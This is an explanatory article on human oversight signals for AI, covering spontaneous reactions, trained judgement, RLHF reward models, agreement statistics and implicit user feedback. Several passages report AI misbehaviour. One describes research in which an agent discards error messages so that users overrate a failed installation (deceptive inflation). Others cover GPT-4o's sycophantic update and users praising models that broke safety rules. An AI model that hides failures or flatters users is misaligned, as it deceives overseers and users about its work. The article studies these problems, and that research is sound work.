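# Spontaneous human reactions and trained judgement as signals for overseeing AI

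## What counts as a spontaneous signal and what counts as trained judgement

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people watch, correct or approve what an AI system does. Much of it relies on oversight signals, which are recorded human responses that serve as evidence of whether the system behaved well. A chatbot user gives one by retyping a question because the first answer missed the point, and a doctor gives one by going through a medical answer line by line with a scoring sheet. Both are overseers, meaning people whose reactions or judgements developers use to train, monitor or approve an AI system.

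Collecting the user's retyped question took almost no effort, while the doctor's scores required a qualified person, some preparation and perhaps half an hour. Developers rely on both kinds of signal, often for the same system.

### How developers use human responses

The best-known use of human signals is in training. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. After that, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach it which of two fluent answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the method with the question of who is president of South Africa. One model named Jacob Zuma, a former president. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person comparing the two answers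 preferred this one.

One such choice provides little information, but developers can use thousands of them to train a reward model, which predicts human approval. They typically take a language model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until it tends to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. Only the gap between the two numbers matters, and a standard formula converts it into the probability that a person would prefer one answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because otherwise it may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

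The reward model therefore replaces the overseer in scoring answers that no human reads. If overseers consistently miss some kind of error, their choices will not train the reward model to give answers with that error lower scores.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors ranking answers to some 33,000 prompts. Data collection has since grown. Lambert writes in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that human reviewers evaluate responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and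 that it also trains its models on written principles.

Human responses also help developers monitor a system already in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor converts users' reactions to its coding model into rewards, and ships an improved version as often as every five hours. The company also uses reactions to measure improvement. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This drop suggests that the model improved, but it is weaker evidence if the same complaints also fed into the reward.

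OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release decision that went badly. Before updating GPT-4o in April 2025, the company had automated test results, hands-on impressions from experienced staff, and an A/B test that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some of the staff thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

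Developers do not always consult people at this stage. Anthropic (2026) reports that it skipped its usual tests with human experts and participants when it assessed a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for chemical and biological weapons risks, and ran only automated tests because the model was not at the frontier.

### The two kinds of signal

A spontaneous signal is an oversight signal that a person can give without instruction or practice, whether or not they know anyone is recording it. Trained judgement is a deliberate evaluation by someone selected and prepared for the task, usually with guidelines to follow and time to check.

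Many spontaneous signals are implicit feedback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as a by-product of things people do for other reasons. Quick clicks (a thumbs-up, a vote, a choice between two answers made in seconds and without guidelines) are different, because the person means to express an opinion. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by classifying feedback by what the person intends, whether they express it deliberately, and whether the system asked for it. In one of its examples, the owner of a household robot might rate the robot's work in an app, or might just wipe the table again after the robot has finished. The second wipe is informative even though the owner isn't trying to teach the robot anything.

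Whether the system asked for feedback also affects how to interpret a lack of it. Users who volunteer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably found the answer very good or very bad, so their clicks are a skewed sample of opinion. A user who doesn't click may be content, or may just have had other things to do.

The contrast between spontaneous signals and trained judgement bundles together four features that can vary independently:

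- **Domain knowledge:** how much the person knows about the subject of the output, such as medicine or tax law.
- **Training in evaluation:** how much practice the person has in judging outputs against a standard, which includes learning to discount a confident tone or mere length.
- **Time spent:** whether the person has a moment to react or an hour to look things up.
- **Intention:** whether the person is trying to evaluate the system at all.

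Suppose a cardiologist asks a chatbot about a heart drug and taps thumbs-down two seconds after it answers. She knows the subject well and intends to evaluate the answer, but she has no training in evaluation and has spent almost no time on it. Her click is a spontaneous signal, though quite possibly a better one than the careful judgement of a layperson trained in evaluation.

This matters when interpreting experiments. Suppose a study finds that physicians with a scoring sheet and an hour for the task catch more errors than users with a thumbs-up/thumbs-down button. The physicians' advantage could come from their medical knowledge, practice with the sheet, or the extra time. Developers need to know which, because giving users more time is much easier than giving them medical training.

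### Six cases

The table places six common cases on the four features. The entries describe typical instances, and most of them have exceptions.

| Case | Domain knowledge | Training in evaluation | Time spent | Intends to evaluate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rephrases a request | Whatever the user happens to have | None | None beyond writing the message | Usually not |
| Brain response to a perceived error | Enough to expect something else | None | A fraction of a second | No |
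| User gives a thumbs-up | Whatever the user happens to have | None | Seconds | Yes |
| Paid crowdworker compares two answers | Usually general | From a short instruction to a full onboarding | Often minutes | Yes |
| Physician scores an answer with a rubric | High | Some practice with the rubric | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Experienced in-house tester tries out a model | High about AI systems, patchy on other subjects | Extensive, much of it on the job | Hours or more | Yes |

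Rephrasing is one of several reactions people have in ordinary conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 real conversations with chatbots, and found that feedback made up more than half of the messages in later turns. Besides rephrasing, users pointed out mistakes, supplied corrections, asked for missing information and occasionally offered praise. Saying that an answer is wrong is closer to evaluating it than rewording the question is, but users do both without preparation.

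Crowdworkers' feedback can be close to a spontaneous reaction or to trained judgement. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not filter them by the quality of their choices. These choices were paid, but otherwise not far from quick, spontaneous reactions. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, gave candidates a screening test, trained those they hired, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Both projects called the result human feedback, so the label alone is a poor guide to which kind of signal they collected.

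In the physician's case, a rubric is a written list of criteria with rules for scoring each. In-house testers may work without one. In the sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", testers may report little more than a feeling. Even a quick feeling counts as trained judgement here, because it depends on the testers' practice. They are experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

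Of the six signals, the brain response is the most purely spontaneous and requires the most technology to use. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and an error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief EEG response that appears when a person perceives a mistake, including one made by a machine. People produce ErrPs involuntarily, but the recording is noisy, so a computer needs a decoder, a program that infers from the recording whether the person perceived an error. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a decoder on recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot behave unexpectedly, with each stretch of EEG labelled as error or no error. The decoder estimates the probability that the person perceived an error, and the robot's reward is one minus that probability, so an 80%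 chance of a perceived error yields a reward of 0.2. According to Kim, many earlier systems also required calibration for each user or adjustment during use.

So a decoder may need training even when the person does not, and this applies well beyond brain signals. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, point out that implicit feedback of any kind must eventually become an explicit reward, and somebody has to build and check the program that converts it. For example, a thumbs-up is already a usable value, but a classifier is needed to recognise a reworded question as a complaint.

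### A faulty answer about a medicine

An invented example will show which faults each signal could pick up. A man of 70 tells an AI assistant that he has a migraine. The headache is new and at one temple, his scalp hurts when he combs his hair, and his jaw aches when he chews. He asks how much paracetamol he can take and wants the answer as a table of times. The assistant replies in one flat line of prose that for a migraine like his he should take two 500 mg tablets every four hours, up to twelve a day.

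The reply has four faults. It ignores the format he asked for, and it is curt. The dose is wrong, since the usual adult maximum is eight such tablets in 24 hours, but it looks plausible because two tablets every four hours adds up to twelve. The reply also endorses his mistaken self-diagnosis. His symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness and needs urgent treatment.

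He will notice the missing table and perhaps the tone. He can't notice that the dose is wrong unless he reads the packet, and being told that he was right about the migraine may even please him. If he writes back to ask again for a table, he points out the most trivial of the four faults. He may give the answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but a developer who saw a thumbs-down would not know whether it was about the table or the dose. His brain might well register the wrong format, but it could hardly register a wrong dose that he believes to be right.

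A physician with a rubric should catch the problems with the dose and the diagnosis if the rubric covers both and she sees the whole conversation. An in-house tester might notice that the reply agrees too readily, having seen this in other conversations, but still miss the twelve-tablet dose. A crowdworker comparing this reply with a neatly formatted one that contains the same wrong dose would probably choose the neat one, which would train the reward model to favor formatting such as tables.

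### Measuring errors and agreement

Any method of finding bad answers can produce false alarms, which are warnings about answers that were fine, and misses, which are errors that pass without a warning. Suppose 100 answers about medicines include 10 with a wrong dose, and a checker flags 12 answers, 6 of them correctly. The other 6 flags are false alarms, and the 4 wrong doses it didn't flag are misses. Researchers often report the same results as precision, the share of flags that were correct (here 50%), and recall, the share of real errors that the checker caught (60%).

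Reducing false alarms often increases misses, and vice versa. Liu, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the user feedback in their labelled conversations. With their instructions, it reached 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall, so about four in ten of its flags were false alarms and it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. An earlier set of instructions produced fewer false alarms (76.0% precision) but more misses (27.0% recall). Newer models may well do better, but a classifier of this kind can only find complaints that users made. It therefore misses all the errors that users never noticed, in addition to the complaints it fails to detect.

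Many detectors output a suspicion score rather than a yes or no, so the balance between false alarms and misses depends on where the developer sets the threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-correct pairs. The AUC is therefore five-sixths, or about 0.83.

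AUC doesn't account for how rare errors are, so a detector can seem excellent and still raise mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers will produce 9 correct warnings and 99 false alarms.

Kappa measures how much people rating the same items agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers acceptable and 10 unacceptable. If they assigned those verdicts at random, they would agree on about 82 answers. If they actually agree on 92, they agree on 10 more than chance would produce, out of a possible 18 more, so kappa is 10/18, or about 0.56. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

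Two researchers on the chatbot study reached a kappa of 0.70 when deciding whether a message contained feedback, and 0.60 when choosing among six finer labels. The crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. If both groups picked each of the two answers about equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the kappa would be only about 0.26.

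High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher figure does not by itself show that the unscreened group judged better, because people also agree when they miss the same error, such as a dose of twelve tablets a day.

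## How a human reaction becomes a score for an AI system

The man who asked about paracetamol could have alerted a developer to the wrong dose only if he had noticed the error, he had expressed a reaction, such as a complaint, and the developer's software had interpreted that reaction correctly. Some errors are lost at each step, so the fraction that reaches the developer is the product of the fractions that get through each step.

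Suppose users notice 30% of a chatbot's errors and visibly react to 10% of those, and a classifier correctly identifies 80% of the reactions. Out of 1,000 errors, users notice 300 and react to 30, and the classifier identifies 24, so 2.4% of errors produce a usable signal. These numbers are invented, and 80% may be too high, since the small classifier that Liu, Zhang and Choi tested missed most of the feedback.

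Different remedies improve different steps. Training mainly helps people notice errors. If trained reviewers notice 60% of errors and write a clear verdict on every answer they read, they catch 600 of every 1,000 errors they see. But if they can read only one answer in 100, they see about 10 of the 1,000 errors and catch 6, fewer than the 24 that come from users. The reviewers' 6 may still be worth more, because they can include errors that no user would notice.

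Better sensors help with expression. If an EEG headset picked up a response to 90% of the errors that users noticed, and the classifier still read 80% of those responses correctly, the yield would rise from 24 to 216. It could not exceed 300 unless the brain also registers errors that the person is unaware of. Without better sensors, even a perfect classifier would raise the yield only from 24 to 30.

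More users provide more chances to catch the same error. If 100 people receive the same wrong answer and each independently has a 2.4% chance of producing a usable signal, the chance of at least one signal is about 91%. But this assumes every error is equally noticeable. If everyone notices 30% of the errors, such as missing tables, but nobody notices the rest, such as wrong but plausible doses, a million users would still miss 700 of the 1,000 errors.

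The multiplication also leaves out false alarms. If 1% of users complain about a good answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 users will complain about it. Developers with many users therefore need to compare complaint rates rather than treat each complaint as proof of an error.

### Interpreting a reaction as a choice

To interpret a reaction, software needs an assumption about how reactions relate to what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every reaction as a choice, even when the person doesn't think of it as one. Their model, developed for robots, has three parts. The choice set contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function translates each of those options into something the robot might do. The rationality parameter, beta (β), represents how reliably the person picks the better option.

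The probability that someone chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × reward), where "reward" is how good the corresponding robot behaviour is by the person's own standards. The exponential function, exp, is always positive and grows quickly, so better options are much more likely to be chosen. Dividing each option's value by the total for all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1.

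When a person can switch a robot off, the choice set has two options. The person can press the button, which corresponds to the robot staying where it is, or do nothing, which corresponds to the robot carrying out its current plan. If the person presses the button, the robot can infer that staying still was probably better than its plan. If the person does nothing, that counts as evidence in favour of the plan. This second inference is sensible when the person is watching closely, but not when they have left the room.

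A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was worse than the person expected, rather than bad in absolute terms. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished robots relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. On this reading, an answer that gets a thumbs-down from a demanding user could be better than one that gets a thumbs-up from a user who expected little.

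Comparisons between two answers are the simplest case, because each option stands for itself. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r(A)) gives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to train reward models on human comparisons. If A is better than B by one point, a person chooses A about 55% of the time with a low β of 0.2 and about 95% of the time with a high β of 3.

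Beta also determines how much a developer should learn from each choice. Suppose the developer initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better one by one point. One choice of A by the high-β person raises the probability that A is better to 95%. Low-β people would have to make 15 independent choices, all for A, to provide the same evidence. If the developer overestimates β, the software will treat nearly random choices as strong evidence.

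Some reactions reveal less than others even when people choose reliably. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same framework to compare four kinds of feedback in simulated navigation tasks. Demonstrations of good behaviour narrowed down the person's goals the most when there were only five pieces of feedback, and comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited. Emergency stops may be quick and easy to give, but they came last in both cases. Each one shows only that stopping was better than continuing on one particular path, which reveals little about what the person wanted instead.

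### When people misperceive what the system did

Under the formula, people choose the better option more than half the time for any positive β, and they do so more reliably as the gap between the options widens. This amounts to assuming that people know what the system did and how good it was, and that their errors are random. The man with the headache doesn't fit this assumption. He believes he has a migraine, so an answer that agrees with him seems better than one that sends him to hospital.

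*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) modifies the formula for people who see only part of what happened. In this version, people choose according to the reward they expect given what they saw, which can differ from the actual reward. In one example, an AI agent tries to install graphics software on a user's computer. The user judges the agent's work from the log, but the agent can run the installation in a way that discards any error messages.

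Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, since the user then won't know that anything needs fixing. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. A user who sees no error message thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the expected reward is −0.6. With a β of 1, the user prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 99% of the time, although it is the worse outcome. They would have to be more than 83% sure that the agent was hiding a failure before they preferred the log with the visible error.

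A higher β makes this worse, because a more consistent person picks the wrong option more often. Asking users to choose more carefully between the same two logs wouldn't help. They need more information, for example from checking whether the software runs, which a trained reviewer with enough time can do.

A reward model trained on such choices learns to score behaviour by how good it looks to people. Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that looks optimal to people but isn't must do at least one of two things. One is deceptive inflation, where the agent leads people to overrate its work more than a truly optimal agent would. The other is overjustification, where it sacrifices real performance to stop people from underrating its work. An agent might overjustify, for instance, by printing a long log that the user doesn't want to prove that it installed something.

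Developers could in principle correct for what people don't see if they knew what people believed. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best behaviour. A method that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard error messages, so developers can't tell from people's choices how they would value each case separately. The simulations also supplied the person's exact beliefs, which no developer knows for real users.

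### Noise, bias and the value of numbers

Noise is random error, and bias is error that leans in one direction. Combining many people's judgements reduces noise but can make bias worse. If 101 judges vote independently on which of two answers is correct, and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. With 1,001 judges, the figures are about 99.9% and 0.1%. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this pattern in 1785.

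A judge who is right 45% of the time might know almost as much as one who is right 55% of the time, but slightly prefer confident answers when the confident answer is usually wrong. The comparison formula can describe such a judge only if β is negative. Software that assumes a positive β would treat the majority's wrong answer as correct, and assign it a higher probability as more votes came in.

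Human preference data is noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI answers after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. As a rough guide, someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would match their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But repeating a comparison can't reveal bias, because someone who is always swayed by a confident tone will choose the same answer both times.

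There is some evidence that annotators' inconsistency is partly systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two datasets of human feedback and found that the inconsistency skewed in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only added random scatter around the same opinions, the averages should have moved much less. However, the removed annotators might also have held different views, so some of the shift may not be error.

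Even judges who are right more often than not can share mistakes, which limits how much adding judges can improve a majority vote. Suppose 101 judges are right 55% of the time on average, but all of them get the same 20% of questions wrong. On the remaining questions, each judge is independently right about 69% of the time. The majority will get nearly all of these remaining questions right, so its overall accuracy will be about 80%, and adding judges can't raise it any further.

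Researchers often summarise the effect of shared mistakes as an effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ). With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 101 judges is about as precise as that of nine independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or ten.

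The best measurements come from LLM judges, which are language models asked to grade or compare the outputs of AI systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% predicted if their errors had been independent. The best single model did just as well. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

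People seem to be more independent than this, though the comparison is unreliable. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and because the human majority defined the correct answer, a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared ten judges built from five small models with three leading models from different companies. The small models' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Agreement between them is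 therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and the leading models' majority vote was the most accurate of the panels they tested on that dataset. Human evaluators who learn from the same guidelines might come to share mistakes in a similar way, but neither study tested this.

### What decision time can add

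A choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the person preferred the winner. In the comparison formula, the probability of choosing an answer depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. A careful person with a weak preference and a careless person with a strong one can therefore make the same choices. Several researchers have proposed using the time people take to decide as a further spontaneous signal.

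They mostly rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which describes a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting towards the better option. The drift, v, equals the difference in reward, and the person decides when the tally reaches either a or −a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the probability of choosing the better option as 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × v)) and the average decision time as (a / v) × tanh(a × v), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as a × v grows. The first expression is the comparison formula with β equal to 2a. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also notes that the two models coincide if one ignores the decision times.

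The table shows the results for a threshold of 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (neither is better) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the difference doubles from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the decision time roughly halves. Decision time is therefore most useful when preferences are strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* confirms this in simulations and reports that adding decision times helped an algorithm find people's favourite options in three datasets of real human choices.

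The strength of a preference matters particularly when people disagree. Suppose nine users each prefer answer A by 0.2, and one user who has spotted a serious fault prefers B by 4. On average the group prefers B by 0.22, yet about 54% of its choices will go to A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that the average preference of such a group can be recovered from choices and response times, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related theoretical result for adapting a reward model to new people, which isn't always possible from choices alone.

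These results hold only if everyone has the same threshold or the differences are known. A quick decision may come from a strong preference or from haste. In the model, a hasty person with a threshold of 0.5 and a weak preference of 0.5 takes about 0.25 units of time, the same as a careful person with a preference of 4. This is a serious problem for crowdwork, where workers' attention varies.

The practical evidence is also mixed. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 98 people choosing between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Its estimate of their average preferences was only slightly closer to the target than an estimate based on choices alone, with similarity scores of about 0.998 and 0.994 out of 1. Choosing between sums of money is also much simpler than comparing two long answers, where people spend much of their time reading.

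*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether response times could help train a better reward model, using real comparisons of AI answers by 227 crowdworkers. The times didn't help, even though the researchers compared them only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. One possible reason is that the recorded times included answering other questions, such as why the annotator preferred an answer. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so there has been little opportunity to try again with a simpler task.

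Agreement between annotators was a more useful sign of how strong a preference was. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave more weight to comparisons on which the four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points. However, both agreement and fast decisions can rest on mistakes.

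## Follow-up messages, edits, mouse movements and gaze

Developers can measure decision times only when they ask people to choose between answers. Most chatbot users never face such a choice; they write another message, correct the text themselves, scroll, or leave. Developers can record these actions cheaply, and several research groups have tried to turn them into training data.

### Finding feedback in conversations

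Developers need a list of what to look for before they can extract feedback from chats. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) proposes five categories, which Liu and colleagues later adopted. For the paper, one researcher read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. The table gives the counts, with invented examples of what the man who asked about paracetamol might write.

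| Category | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "List the times I can take paracetamol, in a table." | 37 |
| Asks for a missing detail | "When would my last dose be?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | "No, the packet says eight tablets a day." | 18 |
| Points out an error without details | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thanks, very helpful." | 9 |

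Earlier research included a sixth category, for messages in which the user ignores an error and continues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because such a message contains no feedback, and only someone who already knows the answer was wrong can recognise it.

To label feedback at scale, a language model reads the conversation along with the definitions, copies out any passage that contains feedback, and names the category. A script then discards passages that don't appear in the user's messages. With Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, this procedure flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. Recall was about 58%. Some of the errors were debatable. For example, one user asked how the model worked, then asked whether they could build it on their own computer, and Mixtral labelled the second question as a request for a missing detail. The researchers then extracted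 about 174,000 pieces of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, roughly 15 negative for every positive. If precision was no better there, more than half of these were not feedback by the researchers' definition.

Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations, including 34 from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for releasing their logs. In the WildChat conversations, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a newer model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, and it labelled 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

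Different definitions explain part of the gap. Peng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about one in seven neutral messages was a related question, which Liu and colleagues might have counted as a request for a missing detail. The small sample probably contributes to the gap too, since a few long conversations supplied many of its later messages.

Even a correctly labelled complaint can be unjustified, because users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of about 186,000, then trained one reward model with the corrections and one without. These few corrections had a large effect on how the reward model treated refusals. On test questions where refusing was right, the model trained with them preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, and the other model only 28.5%. But on harmless requests,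 where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, accuracy was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without.

Praise has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. Some users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Despite this noise, follow-ups can be used to train a useful reward model. Peng and colleagues sorted them into five levels of satisfaction, discarded the neutral level, and trained a model to predict the level from the conversation and the answer. They compared it with eight conventional reward models, most of them from 2024. On a test designed to catch models that favour length and style over accuracy, it scored 69.7% and the best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0% and the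 best conventional model scored 95.1%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long but wrong answers, which would explain the first result.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint often explains what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether that explanation is useful for training. They used GPT-4o-mini to write two sets of new answers for conversations in which users had complained. For one set they gave it only the original request, and for the other they also included the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set and used GPT-4 to score the trained models on two benchmarks.

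On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. When the conversations came from WildChat, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 with the complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons. In the worst case, Mistral's score dropped from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

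Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback was good and the automated scorers failed to recognise its value. For the controlled half of their study, they took answers to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into each in four ways, producing 2,000 faulty answers. For instance, it might reverse cause and effect, or remove the condition from a database command so that it deletes every account instead of just the inactive ones. The same model wrote a complaint about each error. The other half used 1,000 answers that real users had complained about.

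A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also acted as an LLM judge, comparing the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only the cases where just the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, so the judge should always have preferred that revision.

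| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Complaints helped in every row. The small model fixed 59.5% of a subset of inserted errors when it was told only that something was wrong, compared with 49.2% when it wasn't told. But when the large model revised real answers, the judge chose the fixed answer only about a third of the time, and otherwise chose the unfixed one or declared a tie.

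The judge could see the errors. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the inserted error, it was right at least 96% of the time. But revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained relatively more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favour. Models also had trouble judging the errors they couldn't fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on problems it had solved without help, and 72.2% on those it had needed the complaint to solve.

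This could explain some of the disappointing results from Liu and colleagues, who also relied on automated scorers. Such scorers may be particularly likely to miss real improvements on WildBench's harder questions. But nobody has had qualified people rescore those experiments, so the drop on WildBench could also be real.

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than the table suggests. When people checked a sample of the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. The 34% figure depends on those verdicts because they determined which pairs the judge should have got right. If many were wrong, the judge was better than it looks. The verdicts also measured whether a revision did what the user had asked, which favours revisions by a model that had read the request and doesn't show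 that the user was right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not have people compare the revisions directly because the answers were too long and too specialised.

The controlled half is more reliable in this respect, but its complaints are unrealistically good because the model that wrote them had exact information about the error. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the feedback in two training sets. It identified relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real users.

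Much real feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. The second message is an excellent guide to revising that recipe, but it can be poor training data because other users who ask for pasta may not want it vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model filter out such cases, and only 47.9% of the real feedback remained.

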